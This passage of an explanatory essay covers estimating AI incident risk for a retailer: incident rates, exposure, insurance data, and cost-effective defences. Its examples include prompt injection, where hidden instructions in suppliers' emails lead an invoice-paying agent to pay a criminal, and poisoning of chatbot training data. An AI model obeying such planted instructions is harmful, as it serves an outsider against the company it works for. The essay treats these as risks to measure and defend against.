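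Companies without incidents must also report their exposure. If 100 shops each run one agent for a year and two of them have an incident, the rate is 2%. If only those two shops send in records, the rate will look like 100%, with two incidents in two deployment-years.

Trout and colleagues propose a similar record for a database shared by insurers. Their preliminary list includes the model, the type of harm, the estimated loss and the root cause. It has no separate fields for permissions, controls or exposure, although they want insurers to use all three when setting prices. Insurers might be able to add this information later from their customer files, but a retailer reading the database could not.

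### When another organisation's record applies

An accurate incident rate from one company can still mislead another, because similar systems may have different safeguards or attract different numbers of attacks. For attacks, it helps to split the rate into the number of attempts and the share that succeed. Suppose a bank's email agent receives 30 messages with hidden instructions a year and obeys 1% of them, which gives 0.3 incidents a year. The retailer's agent receives three. If it also obeys 1%, its rate is 0.03, a tenth of the bank's. If it obeys 10%, its rate is 0.3, the same as the bank's. The number of attempts probably depends on what criminals think they can gain from each company, so the manager should not copy it from a bank. She could use the bank's success rate if the two agents had the same model, filter and permissions.

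The features that have to match between companies depend on the failure. To learn about a faulty update, an organisation needs data from companies that use the same model version for a similar task. For prompt injection, it needs to know who can supply text that the agent reads and what the agent can do after reading it. The industry may matter more for the size of the loss. Trout and colleagues expect an error in financial services to be riskier than the same error in managing a shop's stock, because it can bring in regulators and cause market losses.

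The more features the manager insists on, the fewer records she will find. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes this problem in searches of public databases. A search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would find few full matches but many partial ones, such as cases involving adults. The paper suggests revising the question when that happens. The manager could likewise accept records from shops that sell clothes or electronics, but she should be slower to accept records about agents that cannot pay out money.

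Reviewers of the paper by Trout and colleagues pointed out that AI agents work in so many industries that a form detailed enough for all of them would burden the companies filling it in. To avoid this, the paper proposes recording general types of agent failure and leaving industry details to existing reporting systems. That seems a sensible compromise as long as the form still covers permissions and controls, because they affect the risk in every industry.

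### A ranking with invented figures

Suppose the manager wants to compare three risks. The retailer's chatbot may give wrong advice that the company then has to honour. A stranger may send hidden instructions to the agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. Someone may also plant false examples in the customer chats used to train the chatbot, which is called data poisoning. She estimates how often each might happen and what it would cost. The last column shows where the nearest category ranks in OWASP's 2026 list, as reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

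| Risk | Incidents a year | Cost of each | Expected loss a year | OWASP place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong chatbot advice | 0.5 to 1 | $20,000 | $10,000 to $20,000 | 7th |
| Prompt injection of the email agent | 0.01 to 0.3 | $500,000 | $5,000 to $150,000 | 1st |
| Data poisoning | 0 to 0.06 | $1 million | $0 to $60,000 | 5th |

The estimates for wrong advice fall in a narrow range because it happens often enough for the retailer to learn from the complaints it receives. The highest estimate for prompt injection is thirty times the lowest, so injection could be a much smaller or much larger risk than wrong advice.

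The expected loss from wrong advice is estimated at $10,000 to $20,000 a year. Injection would match the low estimate at a rate of 0.02 a year and the high estimate at 0.04. Wrong advice is therefore the larger risk if the injection rate is below 0.02, and injection is the larger risk if it is above 0.04. Between those rates, the order depends on how often the chatbot gives wrong advice.

The retailer therefore needs to estimate the injection rate, but only roughly, because the two risks would rank in the same order whether it was 0.1 or 0.2. By the calculation used earlier for companies with no recorded incidents, 150 deployment-years without an injection would put the upper bound at 0.02. Collecting that evidence would take the retailer 150 years with one agent, but 150 similar shops could do it in one year if they noticed every attack.

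She could reduce the loss from an injection instead of finding out how often one happens. If a payment limit cut the cost of an injection from $500,000 to $100,000, the ranking of the two risks would reverse at a rate between 0.1 and 0.2 incidents a year. Wrong advice would be the larger risk over much more of the plausible range of rates.

Data poisoning is harder to rank because the manager may have no evidence that it has ever happened to a shop like hers. It would overtake wrong advice at a rate between 0.01 and 0.02. If she used the midpoint of each range, poisoning would come second with an expected loss of $30,000, but that figure would mostly reflect how high she set the upper limit. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* advises analysts to give no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The thirtyfold range for injection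 is within that limit, but a range that starts at zero is not. She should probably leave poisoning unranked until she has better evidence.

The midpoints also rank the three risks in the same order as OWASP's list. That agreement shouldn't reassure her, because wrong advice would rank first if the injection rate were 0.01 and poisoning never happened.

### Choosing defences by loss avoided per dollar

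The manager has to buy defences, and the best defence available may not be the one against the largest risk. Suppose she estimates annual rates of 0.75 for wrong advice, 0.05 for injection and 0.01 for poisoning, and gets a price for a defence against each.

| Defence | Expected loss a year | Share prevented | Loss avoided | Yearly cost | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the chatbot to approved answers | $15,000 | 60% | $9,000 | $3,000 | $3.00 |
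| Have staff approve the email agent's payments | $25,000 | 80% | $20,000 | $15,000 | $1.33 |
| Check training data before use | $10,000 | 50% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $2.50 |

Injection has the largest expected loss, but its defence prevents the least loss per dollar. With $5,000 to spend, she should limit the chatbot and check the training data. With $20,000, she can afford all three defences, and each prevents more loss than it costs.

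This also changes the injection rate at which her decision would change. Staff approval pays for itself above a rate of about 0.04 a year, but is the best use of her first dollar only above about 0.11. She should therefore work out which rate would change what she buys before she looks for data.

Real rankings also change when cost is considered. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident sharing second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness. A risk-management framework for AI agents ranked tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. A public collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The retailer cannot copy this order because the experts were ranking projects for the whole field.

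Loss avoided per dollar gives one loss of $1 million the same weight as fifty losses of $20,000, but the single large loss might bankrupt a small company that could survive the smaller ones. Such a company could reasonably pay more to avoid the large loss or to insure against it.

Some defences cost so little that a company can adopt them without ranking its risks. OWASP advises companies to assume that prompt injection will eventually succeed and to restrict what the model can do afterwards. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes. The email agent breaks this rule because it reads strangers' messages, sees the company's accounts and sends payments. A company can follow the rule without knowing how often attacks happen, but it needs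 that rate when the restriction is expensive, for example if staff would have to approve thousands of payments.

### Whether past incidents can guide fast-changing systems

Trout and colleagues expect estimates based on past claims to lag behind AI, so they would use performance evaluations as "quasi-actuarial data" until enough claims exist. They still want insurers to build a shared incident database.

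Some of the paper's writers have an interest in the database as well as in a larger market for AI insurance. Trout and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the brokers Aon and Tysers. A specialist insurer with few claims of its own would gain from access to larger rivals' records. Other co-authors come from universities, research groups and AI developers, and according to the paper, they do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

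The two proposals are compatible, because the paper uses incidents and tests for different parts of the estimate. It multiplies the severity of a loss by its probability and by exposure, then adjusts the result for the system's design, the industry and the chance that many customers suffer losses together. Past incidents mainly help estimate severity. The probability comes from performance evaluations, and the exposure comes from records of how much a customer uses AI.

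This division makes sense because costs often go out of date more slowly than error rates. For example, a copyright claim may cost about the same whether a chatbot or an employee copied the text. Old costs are less reliable for estimating the worst cases, since Trout and colleagues expect the largest losses to grow.

Trout and colleagues also describe how early insurers of nuclear power estimated a new risk with very little data. The insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years. A later study found that this was within the right order of magnitude, unlike a government report's estimate of one in 20,000. Trout and colleagues give part of the credit to inspections and specialist engineers. The example shows that technical knowledge can partly replace a long record of losses, but it is a single success. By the paper's figures, the cycle of developing nuclear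 plants and learning from their use takes about 50 years, compared with about eight months for AI agents, so a nuclear insurer's estimate could stay useful for much longer.

### Whether test results predict losses

Trout and colleagues do not show that AI systems with better test scores go on to cause smaller losses. They expect an early period of frequent audits to reveal which evaluation methods are most predictive. In the meantime, they want insurers to use the scores when setting prices. They argue that a test examines the customer's current system, while an industry average describes other companies' older ones.

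A test can supply much of the estimate for wrong chatbot advice. Suppose the manager asks her chatbot 500 realistic questions and gets five wrong answers, a rate of 1%. If customers ask 10,000 questions a year, she should expect about 100 wrong answers. From her complaint records, she estimates that one wrong answer in 150 leads to a serious loss, which gives about 0.7 incidents a year. If a new version gets ten of the 500 questions wrong, she can expect the rate to double and can delay the update before it affects customers. She still needs records of past incidents to estimate how often a wrong answer leads to a serious loss, because the test doesn't measure that.

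Tests help much less with prompt injection because they do not measure how often criminals attempt it. The manager therefore cannot use them to find out whether her injection rate is above 0.04. Trout and colleagues themselves expect that insurers will always struggle to price the criminal misuse of AI.

Cyber insurance offers some indirect evidence. The quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) consistently had ratios more than 20% below the market's. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to careful customer selection and help with security. However, a group chosen for its low ratios would beat the average to some extent by luck alone, and high prices also lower the ratio. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy, but companies that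 buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Neither comparison tests whether a security score predicts losses.

Car crash tests are a better precedent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, funded by US insurers, rates how well cars protect people in a crash. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to design changes prompted by the ratings. Researchers could measure the change because they had records of real crashes as well as test results.

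To check AI tests in the same way, researchers would need incident records and exposure data for many systems with known scores. Suppose email agents with poor scores average 0.04 prompt injection incidents each per year, and those with good scores average 0.02. With 50 agents in each group, researchers would expect two incidents and one over a year, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each group, they would expect 40 and 20. An industry that wanted to replace loss data with tests would therefore still need a shared incident database to find out whether the tests worked.

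### What insurers hold and why they may not pool it

Insurers' claims files record the costs of incidents, which public databases usually lack, and their application forms describe customers' systems and precautions. Insurers also know which customers made no claim, which gives them a starting point for estimating exposure.

These records could help most with the retailer's rarest and most expensive risks. Suppose its policy covers only losses above $25,000. The insurer would never hear about wrong advice that cost $20,000, but the retailer can count those cases itself. The insurer would hear about an injection attack that cost $500,000, which the retailer may never have experienced. An insurer with 500 similar customers could therefore have a reasonable estimate of the figure the manager needs.

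An insurer probably could not supply this evidence at present, because more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was still under policies that never mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. If a prompt injection made an agent pay a criminal, the insurer might record the claim as ordinary payment fraud. Many insurers are now excluding AI losses from these policies, which makes the policies clearer, but insurers learn less about excluded losses because they may never become claims.

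Insurers tend to measure exposure by a customer's revenue or number of employees. Neither is a good guide to AI use, because a large company may run one small trial while a small company lets AI agents handle every order. Trout and colleagues note that AI use typically jumps when a company moves from a trial to regular operation.

Competition is the main reason insurers may not pool their data. An insurer that knows which AI agents cause losses can charge careful customers less and leave risky ones to its rivals. US antitrust law does not stop insurers from sharing claims data, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts them. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage sharing. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from legal claims.

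Trout and colleagues reply that AI data lose their value within months, so an insurer gains little by keeping them private. But an advantage of a few months may be enough to win customers in a new market, and each new batch of claims could renew it. Cyber insurers faced the same choice, and several major ones waited until 2021 to form CyberAcuView, a company that analyses their combined data.

Data collection for AI has begun on a small scale. Some large brokers are building datasets of AI incidents. A few specialist insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI failures, with limits of up to $50 million, and claims on those policies will be identifiable as AI losses. Trout and colleagues also want model providers and cloud companies to send insurers usage data, such as the model version, the tools an agent calls and whether safety filters are on. This data would fill in several of the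 ten fields without any work by the retailer, but it would also give the insurer a detailed view of the retailer's business.

The manager would benefit only if insurers shared the resulting rates with their customers. CyberAcuView provides its analysis to its members, which are insurers.
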